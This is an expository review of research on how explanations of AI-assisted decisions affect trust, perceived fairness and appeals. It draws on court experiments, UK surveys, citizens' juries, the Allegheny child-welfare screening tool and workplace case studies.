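In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported that people who imagined losing in court trusted the ruling more if they had read an explanation of the AI behind it. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to picture an unfavourable decision that a court had made with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The announcement of the research, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), gives these averages on a seven-point scale:

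| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The announcement does not include the spread of individual ratings. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, which is common on scales like this, explanations raised confidence in the process by about 0.9 standard deviations and lowered the intention to appeal by 0.5 to 0.6. Psychologists would usually call these large and medium effects, respectively. But the headline overstates the result, because even with an explanation, average confidence was barely above the scale's midpoint of 4, emotional confidence was below it, and people still leaned towards appealing.

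*Professor Brian Barry*, a Trinity College Dublin staff profile, lists a 2025 workshop paper, *Explanation matters*, that appears to present the same research. The researchers think explanations build trust through procedural justice, the sense that a process is fair, which the paper's full title mentions. Feeling respected was the strongest part of this sense of fairness and accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. However, the researchers varied the explanation and not the respect. Someone who trusted the ruling for another reason might also have rated the court as more respectful, so these percentages don't establish whether the respect or the trust came first.

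### What fewer appeals could mean

The three groups read different things about the AI, but the announcement describes no difference in whether the ruling was correct. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations discouraged hopeless appeals or good ones.

Suppose that 1,000 people lose in court and that 200 of the rulings are wrong. An explanation that helps people judge their own case could reduce appeals by exactly as much as one that only calms them down:

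| | No explanation | Informative explanation | Calming explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 200 wrong rulings | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| Appeals against the 800 right rulings | 400 | 240 | 320 |
| All appeals | 500 | 400 | 400 |

Compared with no explanation, the informative explanation leads 60 more people to challenge a wrong ruling, and the calming one leads 20 fewer to do so. A researcher who saw only the total would think the two explanations had the same effect.

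Researchers could test explanations by giving some participants a ruling that rests on a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, and others the same ruling without the mistake. A good explanation should increase appeals against the faulty ruling and reduce appeals against the sound one.

In the Dublin results, reading a general description of how an AI system works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. The general description is the same for everybody, so it can't reveal a mistake in one person's case. Most of the reduction apparently did not require people to learn anything about their own case. This may be rational, since someone who learns that a court uses a careful method has some reason to expect an appeal to fail, but a careless court could describe its method just as reassuringly.

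### Explanations without information

Psychologists have long known that giving a reason can persuade people even when the reason tells them nothing. In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information. About as many (94%) agreed when the person claimed to be in a hurry.

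In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with software. They had 30 people try a prototype that recommended meals in a laboratory. One group saw real explanations, another saw explanations that contained no information, and a third saw no explanations. People who saw the empty explanations reported about as much trust as people who saw the real ones.

With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Choosing a meal is also very unlike losing a benefit. In the photocopier experiment, the empty reason had no effect when the request was for 20 copies. With or without it, 24% of people agreed, compared with 42% when the person asking said they were in a hurry. People may pay more attention to a reason when they have more to lose by accepting it. If so, an empty explanation would be less likely to satisfy a refused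 borrower than someone choosing lunch.

The court experiment compared explanations only with no explanation, so it can't show how much their content contributed to trust. Another group could have read an equally long and courteous text that said nothing about the AI. If that group's trust had also risen to around 4.2, the content of the explanations would have contributed little. This comparison is especially worthwhile given the finding about respect, because a court can sound respectful without giving any useful information.

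### What makes a decision seem fair

Someone who calls a decision unfair may mean that the result was wrong (distributive fairness), that the process was bad (procedural fairness), or that nobody told them enough (informational fairness). In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people about an imagined loan application. They varied whether the process included an explanation, whether a human oversaw it, and whether the applicant could contest the decision.

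Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest a decision made the process seem fairer. Both judgments contributed to how fair people thought the decision was overall, so a lender that offers only an explanation or only a way to object would leave out something people care about. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight affected these judgments.

Participants' comments also showed that some of their wishes conflicted. They wanted enough information to understand the decision without being overwhelmed, a human involved but also a quick answer, and a lender that considered personal circumstances but treated everyone the same way.

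Participants gave these ratings to a process that none of them had used. They never learned what happened when someone objected, so a right to contest could make the process seem fairer even if the lender rejected every challenge.

The type of explanation may matter less than designers suppose. In a series of experiments published in 2018, people read about automated decisions on matters such as loans and promotions, along with one of four kinds of explanation. For our refused applicant, these would be:

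- how much her income and missed payments each counted
- what change would have got her the loan
- the story of a similar past borrower who had defaulted
- how people of her age or in her line of work had fared

When participants compared several kinds of explanation, they tended to find explanations based on a similar borrower less fair. When they saw only one kind, differences between the decisions outweighed any effect of the explanation. Real applicants normally get only one letter, so a lender that asked a panel to rank four draft letters could act on preferences its customers would never have formed.

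In a later experiment on automated loan approval, researchers gave some participants the same explanations as others plus additional ones. How adequately informed participants felt depended on the amount of information they received and on how much they thought they knew about AI. Those who felt better informed also considered the system more trustworthy. In their comments, participants asked for explanations that agreed with each other, showed whether increasing a factor helps or hurts an application, and suggested steps they could take.

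### Human judges, AI judges and bad news

Many people think a judge should be human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one. The gap shrank when the parties got a hearing and when the AI's decision was easier to interpret. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans are more accurate and consider a case more thoroughly. An explanation could reduce the gap by showing that an AI system had considered the case, or just by giving that impression.

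Most proposals for courts keep a judge in charge. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Leaving the final decision to a human helped to close the fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions.

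Human involvement helped here but made no clear difference in Yurrita and colleagues' loan scenario, and the reason is not obvious. People may expect a judge to weigh their circumstances and a bank to apply a formula. The loan experiment was also much smaller and might have missed a modest effect. Whatever the reason, a defendant who feels safer because a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation may overestimate how often judges catch its mistakes.

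Some studies have found that people prefer automated decisions to human ones, for example in traffic control and university admissions. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, by Esch, Fares and colleagues, 329 participants were to receive topics for a university course. The process was identical for all of them, but some heard that a lecturer was responsible for it and others that an AI system was. Their view of the allocation depended on whether they got a topic they liked, not on who had supposedly made the decision.

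The outcome of a decision matters for explanations because the people who most need one have just had bad news. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, studied transparency together with how favourable the outcome was, and concluded that transparency affects people's perceptions in a more nuanced way than earlier work had suggested. A lender that tests its explanation letters on approved customers could therefore learn very little about how refused applicants will react.

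Fair treatment can make bad news easier to accept, at least in legal settings. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) note in *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions* that many studies have linked seeing a procedure as fair to more trust in legal authorities and less intention to protest against their decisions. They also suggest that the effect may depend on whether people attribute what happened to causes outside themselves. A borrower who knows she missed two payments might react differently to a considerate letter than a borrower who blames the bank's software.

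### Feeling fairly treated, understanding the decision and spotting an error

An explanation can make people feel fairly treated even if it doesn't help them understand the decision. Even people who understand the decision may not be able to tell that it is wrong. Suppose our lender has mistakenly recorded another customer's two missed payments in the applicant's file, and is choosing between two letters.

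In the warmer letter, the lender tells the applicant that it knows how much the loan matters to her, that its system compares every application with thousands of others, and that a trained employee takes responsibility for the result. The plainer letter reads: "Your score was 40 and the minimum is 50. We deducted 10 points for missed payments in March and April."

The applicant might well rate the warmer letter as more respectful, but only the plainer one would let her understand the refusal and spot the mistake, since she knows she paid in March and April.

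Researchers need a different test for each outcome. A rating scale can measure whether a loan applicant feels fairly treated. To test whether she understands the decision, they could ask her to predict what the lender would decide if she earned 40,000. Asking whether she understands is not enough, because people can feel well informed by an explanation that contains little information. To test whether she can spot an error, they have to put one in the file and see whether she reports it. They also have to include files without errors, because otherwise an applicant who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

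The court experiment measured trust and the intention to appeal, and Yurrita and colleagues measured perceived fairness. Neither result shows whether people could have found a mistake. An intention to appeal is better evidence of that than a fairness rating, but people can want to appeal a correct ruling just because they lost.

People may also need to know more than how the score works to understand a decision. Kolářová and Schmude argue that people want to know what an algorithmic system is for and which values guide its use, because they treat such systems as if they had intentions. Their paper doesn't test this claim, but researchers could test it by adding the lender's reasons for its rule to the plainer letter and measuring all three outcomes.

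### Imagined losses and real ones

Researchers can't ethically refuse hundreds of people a benefit to see how they react, but they can ask people to imagine such a decision. Using a scenario also lets researchers change one detail while keeping everything else the same. However, the results may not apply to people who have really lost something.

Participants who imagine a court ruling know only what the scenario tells them about whether they deserved to lose. A real defendant knows where he was on the night of the alleged crime, and a real applicant knows which bills she paid. People most often use this kind of private knowledge to recognise a false statement in an explanation, so experiments with imagined scenarios may underestimate how useful specific explanations are. They may also overestimate how easily a general description satisfies people, because participants have no facts of their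 own to check it against.

An imaginary appeal also takes no money or effort. To file a real one, a person may have to find a form, meet a deadline, pay a fee or take a day off work, and she may worry about annoying an agency she will need again. Many of those who chose 5 or 6 on the seven-point scale would probably never file an appeal. On the other hand, someone who can't pay the rent without a benefit has a much stronger reason to fight for it than someone paid a small fee to take a survey. It is therefore hard to say whether explanations would discourage more appeals in real life than in imagined cases, or fewer.

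Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review by Holli Sargeant, found no study of how AI affected people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. Evaluations relied instead on the tools' operators' own reports of time saved and satisfaction. The review also cites evidence that some demographic groups already fare worse in the justice system. The average effect in a general sample of adults could hide a large effect on people who are already less likely to appeal.

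An agency could learn more by adding a fuller explanation to a random half of its refusal letters and tracking what happened. It would have to count successful appeals, not just calculate the success rate. In the example of 1,000 rulings, suppose every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds and every other appeal fails. With no explanation, 100 of 500 appeals succeed, or 20%. With the calming explanation, 80 of 400 succeed, also 20%. The agency could report that appeals had fallen by a fifth and the success rate had not changed, while 20 more people were left with a wrong decision.

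## Surveys and citizens' juries

In late 2024, 62% of UK adults in a national survey said that AI decisions should always come with an explanation. In 2019, 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering much the same issue, and none of them thought that AI decisions need explaining in every context. Opinion may have shifted between 2019 and 2024, but the researchers also asked the two groups very different questions.

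### What the British surveys found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, has surveyed the public twice with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) covers 4,010 adults surveyed in late 2022, and a 2025 report with the same title covers 3,513 surveyed in late 2024. Both surveys used panels that recruit members at random, so the results should reflect the population better than a poll of volunteers would.

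People first read that AI systems often aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain a system's decision. They then picked the statement closest to their own view:

| Statement (shortened) | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is more important than an explanation | 10% | 8% |
| Explain in some circumstances, even if that makes the decision less accurate | 26% | up to 30% |
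| Always explain, even if that makes all decisions less accurate | 22% | 25% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% | 37% |

The other 11% in 2022 gave no opinion, and the 30% for 2024 includes people who gave no opinion. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the 2024 survey, gives 31% for the last statement. That matches the 2022 figure and may be a mistake.

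The 62% includes everyone who chose either of the last two statements. But people who chose the last one objected to computers making the decisions at all, so we don't know whether they would give up accuracy for an explanation if a computer did decide. Of those who chose one of the other three statements in 2022, 17% put accuracy first, 38% always wanted an explanation, and 45% wanted one in some circumstances. In 2024, people under 35 most often chose "some circumstances", while those aged 55 and over most often wanted humans to decide.

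The question also left out how much accuracy people would give up to get an explanation. Someone might accept one extra mistake in 1,000 decisions, but not 100.

Explanations are popular when people don't have to give up anything to get them. The surveys asked what would make people more comfortable with AI and let them choose any number of answers. In 2024, 61% chose information on how AI systems had made decisions about them, 65% chose procedures for appealing decisions, and 72% chose laws and regulations. All three figures had risen since 2022, though the two samples differ somewhat.

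People's concerns varied with the type of decision. In 2024, 54% worried about a lack of transparency when AI assesses loan or welfare applications, compared with 41% when it looks for signs of cancer in a scan. For loans, more people (59%) worried that the technology would not account for individual differences. An explanation would not remove that worry, because our lender could explain its formula perfectly to the refused applicant and the formula would still use only her income and missed payments.

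Most respondents were also judging uses of AI they had only just heard of. Before the 2024 survey, 24% knew that AI can assess how likely someone is to repay a loan, and 18% knew it can assess eligibility for welfare.

### Oversight in 47 countries

Support for outside control of AI extends beyond Britain. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries on behalf of the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. In the survey, 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, but only 43% thought current laws were adequate. As for who should regulate AI, 76% expected international laws and 69% expected regulation by their own government.

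People who want a regulator do not necessarily want a letter explaining each decision. Some might be content for the regulator to inspect lenders without telling applicants anything about their own cases.

### Income, ethnicity and discrimination

The 2024 survey recruited extra people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people. It found that 63% of the public were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 68% of people on lower incomes and 69% of those with few digital skills. People on low incomes also saw less benefit relative to their concerns for most uses of AI, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, ethnicity and digital skills.

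Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, compared with 59% of the public. Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black respondents, 52% of Asian respondents and 39% of the public. But these groups were not more negative about AI in general. Asian respondents were more likely than others to think the benefits outweighed the concerns for most uses.

Only 198 Black people took part, so a percentage for this group could easily be off by about seven points in either direction. The gap on welfare is probably real, but the survey could have missed smaller gaps. The 2022 survey included 90 Black respondents, too few for reliable results by ethnicity.

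The published results break down the answers on explanation and accuracy only by age, so they don't show whether the people most worried about AI in welfare or policing are also the ones who most want explanations. They also don't compare people who have experienced discrimination with people who haven't. Someone banks have treated unfairly for years might want an explanation more than other people do, or might think it worthless without an independent audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute has made the survey data public, so researchers could at least compare the answers by income and ethnicity, though these are only rough substitutes for experience of discrimination.

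### How a citizens' jury works

A survey records what people think after a few seconds, often about something unfamiliar, while a citizens' jury is designed to find out what they would think if they had time to learn about it. The American Ned Crosby developed the method in the 1970s. Organisers bring together a small group that resembles the population, pay its members for several days of work, and let them question expert witnesses. The jurors discuss the issue in small groups and together, and then answer the organisers' questions. Unlike court jurors, they don't decide a case and don't have to agree.

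The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, needed to know what people expect from explanations before writing guidance for organisations. It commissioned two juries with a Manchester research centre for patient safety, which met in February 2019. *Project explAIn* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2019) summarises the results, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same two juries in more detail.

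From 451 applicants, the organisers chose 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry. They matched them to the population of England by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and also by how comfortable they were with automated decisions. The witnesses included a lawyer, one expert who argued for accuracy and another who argued for explanations. Jurors then considered four situations and chose one of three imaginary systems for each:

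- System A is right 75% of the time, and people can trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B is right 85% of the time, and people know which factors matter but not how.
- System C is right 95% of the time and gives no explanation.

### How the jurors voted

The two health scenarios were diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. In the others, a company shortlisted job applicants, and a police force selected offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

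| | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Jurors wanted accuracy in health care because mistakes kill patients and waste kidneys, and stroke patients need treatment quickly. They thought an explanation could come later, and that patients could do little with one, since they can't change the medical facts. Jurors in Coventry said of the kidney scenario, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won".

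The comparison applies to patients who get a kidney, but those who are passed over have more reason to ask why. One juror worried that the system would favour healthier patients, since there would be little data on how sicker patients fare after a transplant.

Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment because jurors doubted that there is always one best person for a job. They wanted rejected applicants to be able to learn how to improve and to challenge the decision. In the criminal justice scenario, they thought an explanation could help offenders change and would allow a conversation with the police. Some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all. Jurors who preferred the most accurate system pointed to public safety or hoped that it would remove the prejudices of individual officers.

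Jurors also hoped that explanations would prove that there was no bias, which one applicant's explanation can't do.

Most jurors wanted AI decisions to be explained where a human would normally give reasons, and only one wanted explanations where a human would not give them. The juries didn't discuss loans, but by this standard a lender should explain a refusal. Lending also resembles recruitment more than stroke diagnosis because applicants can change some of the facts behind a decision and may want to challenge others.

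### How firm the votes are

A survey question about how important explanations are doesn't show whether people would give something up to get them. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors said it was at least fairly important for the person to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that provided one.

The two juries gave similar answers except on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems. With only one jury, the finding on recruitment would have depended on the city.

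The choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke survivors. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which makes the comparison between health and other fields less certain.

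The organisers also made up the accuracy figures. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute note that some experts consider the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one, because there are ways to explain even very accurate systems. They kept the choice to see how much explanations mattered to people. A real hospital or police force may not face this choice, so the votes are poor evidence about which system it should buy.

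The figures that jurors saw described the systems before any appeals, and appeals could narrow the gap between them. In 100 decisions, System A makes 25 mistakes and System C makes 5. If explanations allowed people to get 20 of System A's mistakes corrected, and nobody could find the mistakes in System C, both would end up with 5. A rejected job applicant might have weeks to appeal, but an urgent stroke diagnosis leaves no time to do so.

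McGrath's *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reads the same results as a sign of ambivalence and argues that other forms of explanation could have led to different findings. For example, jurors could have considered a system that gives no reasons for individual decisions but has a public record of its safety tests.

### How the question changes the answer

Someone who wants accuracy in hospitals and explanations in courts would probably choose "explain in some circumstances" in the British surveys, an answer that the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute count as support for explanations. In the juries, the same person would cast two votes for accuracy and perhaps two for explanations. The institutes' 2023 report cites the juries as evidence that people put explainability before accuracy, although the health votes overwhelmingly favoured accuracy.

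Participants in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) read that more accurate AI is often less explainable, then used a slider to set the balance between accuracy and explainability for several uses of AI. They valued explanations but gave priority to accuracy.

Surveys can also ask people to weigh explanations against other features of an AI system. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports on a study of AI systems that process applications for government permits. Cost and accuracy appeared to influence people's preferences more than transparency or human involvement did. Permits are usually routine, so people might have chosen differently for prison sentences.

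The studies are easier to reconcile if people's preferences depend on the decision. In a review of earlier research, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) reports that people weighing accuracy against explanation consider how serious the consequences are, whether the decision is mechanical or a matter of judgement, whether there will be another chance, and whether the information would help them do something. People asked a single question about "AI decisions" have to imagine these details, so one person may think of a cancer scan and another of a benefit claim.

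### Wanting an explanation and using one

People can easily say in a survey that they want an explanation, but reading one takes time, and understanding it may take knowledge they lack. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, about half of the people in the 47-country survey said they didn't feel they understood AI or when and how it is used. Some jurors also doubted that people would understand an explanation, or be in a fit state to take it in when they received it.

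People's reports of their own behaviour also differ from what they ask of institutions. In the same survey, two in three employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and over half avoided revealing when they had used it. Using a chatbot at work is less serious than being refused a loan, but these answers are a reason not to assume that people who call for transparency will study the explanations they receive.

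Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people because of errors in its records, and sends each an explanation that would reveal the error. If 60 read it, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it complain, the lender learns of 15 of its 100 mistakes. A lender could find the real numbers by counting how many people open the explanation, testing whether they understand it, and recording who challenges the decision. A survey showing that 62% want explanations does not measure any of these steps.

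People can reasonably want a right to explanations even if they rarely use it. They may hope never to need it, and some jurors valued explanations as a way for others to find biases in the system. A survey could distinguish people's motives by asking whether they would read an explanation themselves or mainly want institutions to know that someone could ask for one.

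## Studies of explanations in working organisations

Staff at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have worked with an AI risk score since August 2016, and the county deliberately tells them very little about how the score works. Unlike most participants in experiments, they have managers, colleagues, a heavy workload and habits from before the score existed. Researchers who study such workplaces can rarely assign people to groups at random, but they can observe how people make real decisions.

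### A risk score for families

When a teacher or relative reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The records contain hundreds of items, including earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment, and screeners can't go through them all systematically. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) condenses them into a score from 1 to 20.

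De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how an early version of the tool worked. One model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool ranked each estimate on a scale from 1 to 20 and showed the highest score for any child in the family. If two children scored 7 and 12 for removal, and 15 and 9 for another report, the screener saw 15, with no sign of which child or outcome it referred to. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could still decide against investigating.

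Allegheny County's Department of Human Services still presents the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as in use. On its page of the same name, the department says the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. In a 2024 report, the department says screeners always keep the discretion to weigh the score against other information.

The models predict the removal of a child, which is the county's own decision, so "harm" is a loose description of what they predict. One screener objected that an investigation makes removal more likely, since "we're the only ones that can remove the children". Someone who reads the score as a measure of immediate danger will misunderstand it, even if it is calculated correctly.

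### What the screeners knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The county had published detailed documents about the tool online, but gave its staff minimal information because the designers feared staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff remembered some training in how to run the tool, but few could recall anyone telling them which facts it used. The screen showed them a number or a mandatory message, without reasons.

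They worked out explanations for themselves. Screeners bet on what a family's score would be, discussed surprising scores across the office, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. The last method is a homemade version of the queries that Huang and Grote want to offer to people subject to AI decisions. The results were mixed:

| What staff believed | What the model did |
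|---|---|
| Earlier reports raise the score | They did |
| Younger children raise the score | Largely true |
| More people in a report raise the score | True of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it |
| Receiving public welfare raises the score | The model stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The current allegation makes no difference (some staff) | The broad type of allegation had counted since 2018 |

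One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. A screener compared using the tool to religious faith.

Staff used these theories to judge whether a score made sense. If they thought it was high because two divorcing parents kept reporting each other, they gave it less weight. In one case, the score seemed to be high mainly because of the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but staff chose to investigate because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no data on the visit, so a list of the factors behind the score could not have included it.

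Staff did not always follow their own judgment. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory flags, and several staff believed there was an unspoken limit. One worker said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to give written reasons for overriding a flag, which they found tedious. Some had stopped giving feedback because the only replies they got were explanations of why the score was right.

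Researchers relying on interviews alone would have missed some of this pressure. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation but then, while a researcher watched, saw a high score that was still below the mandatory level and switched to recommending an investigation.

Many of the staff wanted to know which factors the tool used and how much weight each had, and one suggested showing the top three factors for each score. That would have corrected some of their mistaken theories. It could also have helped supervisors justify their decisions to the caseworkers who carry out investigations and never see the score. However, if staff follow a score because they think management is counting their overrides, explaining the score better does not remove that reason.

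### When the tool showed the wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had treated facts in a family's records as if they didn't exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, up to the end of 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but the rest created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately.

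Staff clearly took the tool into account. After its launch, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among families whose recalculated score called for a mandatory flag. The share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for.

They also didn't follow it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they treated the ones whose score was too low very differently from the rest:

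| | Score displayed too low | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chose to investigate | almost 60% | about 30% |
| Share of investigations that led to a case | more than half | 15% |

The second row suggests that these were good decisions, because a different worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. If caseworkers didn't see the score at that stage either, it can't have directly influenced that choice.

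Staff did less well when the displayed score was too high. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since the correct score for a family wrongly shown as 18 might have been 17. The recalculated score is also only the model's prediction with the correct data, and in some cases it used information that changed after the decision.

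### How they caught errors without an explanation

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important factor was that staff could still see the family's records. If the tool wrongly counted no earlier reports, the screener could open the file and find three. Staff had also heard the call, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

Another possible explanation is that staff did not notice that the scores were wrong. The staff whom Kawakami and colleagues met generally disregarded scores in the middle of the range, roughly 10 to 14, because they didn't know what to make of them. A screener who ignores an incorrect score of 12 and decides from the file will tend to agree with the correct score, because that score comes from the same file. This would explain why staff handled individual families well but apparently did not discover the fault behind the wrong scores.

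An explanation could have made the fault visible, for example by showing "Earlier reports: 0" beside a file with three earlier reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this possible, but they also think staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file, a risk consistent with the experiments on overreliance. Their data can't show whether explanations would have helped, because nobody at the hotline saw any.

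The protection may also have weakened. At least four of the nine screeners in the later study had never done the job without the tool, and workers believed they disagreed with it less often than before. The county cannot know whether today's staff would do as well unless another fault occurs or it tests them on old cases.

Staff may have corrected racial bias as well as technical faults. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the disparity by overriding them. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), written by members of that research team, quotes a worker who considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to a child's current situation.

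Allegheny County gives the tool more credit than the research on overrides does. Its *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports an estimate that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) narrowed the gap between Black and white children in removals after an investigation from 4.3% to 1.2%. Both findings could be right, because the research on overrides compares the staff's decisions with what the tool alone would have recommended, while the county's estimate concerns what changed when staff began using the tool.

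### Little time and ready excuses

Other child welfare offices have even less time for explanations. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a Colorado county where, in most cases, a team of screeners decides after one or two minutes of discussion. The whole review takes five to ten minutes, much of it spent listing what makes abuse more or less likely. Reading a long list of SHAP values would take time from that discussion, although a short list might speed it up.

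Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When a score contradicted their decision, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past or didn't know the context, and they were unlikely to change their minds.

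Allegheny's screeners gave much the same reasons for overriding scores. These can be good reasons, but workers could give them in almost any case, so a transcript of a worker saying "it doesn't know the context" can't show whether the worker was right. The Allegheny fault is more informative because researchers could check whether staff departed from the score more often when the score was wrong.

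### Showing what colleagues did

The screeners who talked over a strange score wanted to know what their colleagues made of it. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes building this into the software. With "social transparency", the software shows, next to the AI's recommendation, who received similar advice before, what they did with it, when and why. The fictional salesman Aziz lacked this information. Ehsan and Riedl point out that this approach requires no change to the model, so it works even when nobody can inspect its inner workings.

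The idea came from interviews in which 29 people who use or build AI systems discussed an imaginary pricing tool. Such interviews can show what people would like and why, but not whether getting it would improve their decisions.

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) studies explainable AI in two companies. The term "sociotechnical gap" comes from the computer scientist Mark Ackerman, who used it for the distance between what people need from a system at work and what the technology can provide. In explainable AI, a tool can explain its calculation correctly and still leave out what users need in order to act.

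A large technology company spent $5 million on a tool that recommended prices for deals typically worth $500,000 to $2 million. Only 10% of the sales staff used it, although it was 90% accurate by the company's own measure and showed its confidence in each price and the three most important factors behind it.

Junior sellers found the tool "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it. Senior sellers thought they knew better than the tool. Rejecting a price led to audits and escalations. The sellers wanted to see how others, particularly senior colleagues, had handled similar prices. None of their complaints called for a fourth factor on the screen.

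The researchers first tried a shared spreadsheet in which sellers recorded whether they had accepted a doubtful price and gave a tweet-length reason. It had more than 400 entries within a week, and use of the tool rose to 42%. After the company built the same information into the software, use reached 87%.

The second company sold cybersecurity to banks. Its $10 million system recommended which openings in a firewall to close. The company put the system's accuracy at 92%, but only 2% of the analysts used it. The analysts knew that a colleague had lost her job after following a mistaken recommendation. One analyst said the AI "has nothing to lose". The company added records of past decisions, which showed the outcome and the years of experience of the analyst who had made the decision, but no names. Within a month, 93% of analysts were using the system.

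This increase is enormous, but the company made other changes at the same time. It renegotiated its contract with the software's supplier so that analysts bore less of the liability, changed its training, and told analysts more about the data. The analysts had been afraid of taking the blame, so the new contract alone might explain much of the difference. The spreadsheet is better evidence for social transparency because it was a smaller, more isolated change, though the sellers knew that researchers were trying to get them to use the tool.

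Analysts can also use a system more without making better decisions. Suppose the security system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 8% are wrong, and analysts accept every recommendation they use. If they use 2% of them, they accept about 18 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones. If they use 94%, they accept about 865 right ones and 75 wrong ones. Whether the company is better off depends on how much harm the mistakes do and whether the records of past decisions help analysts catch them. Ehsan and colleagues measured use and asked people about their experience, but don't report how many wrong recommendations analysts accepted.

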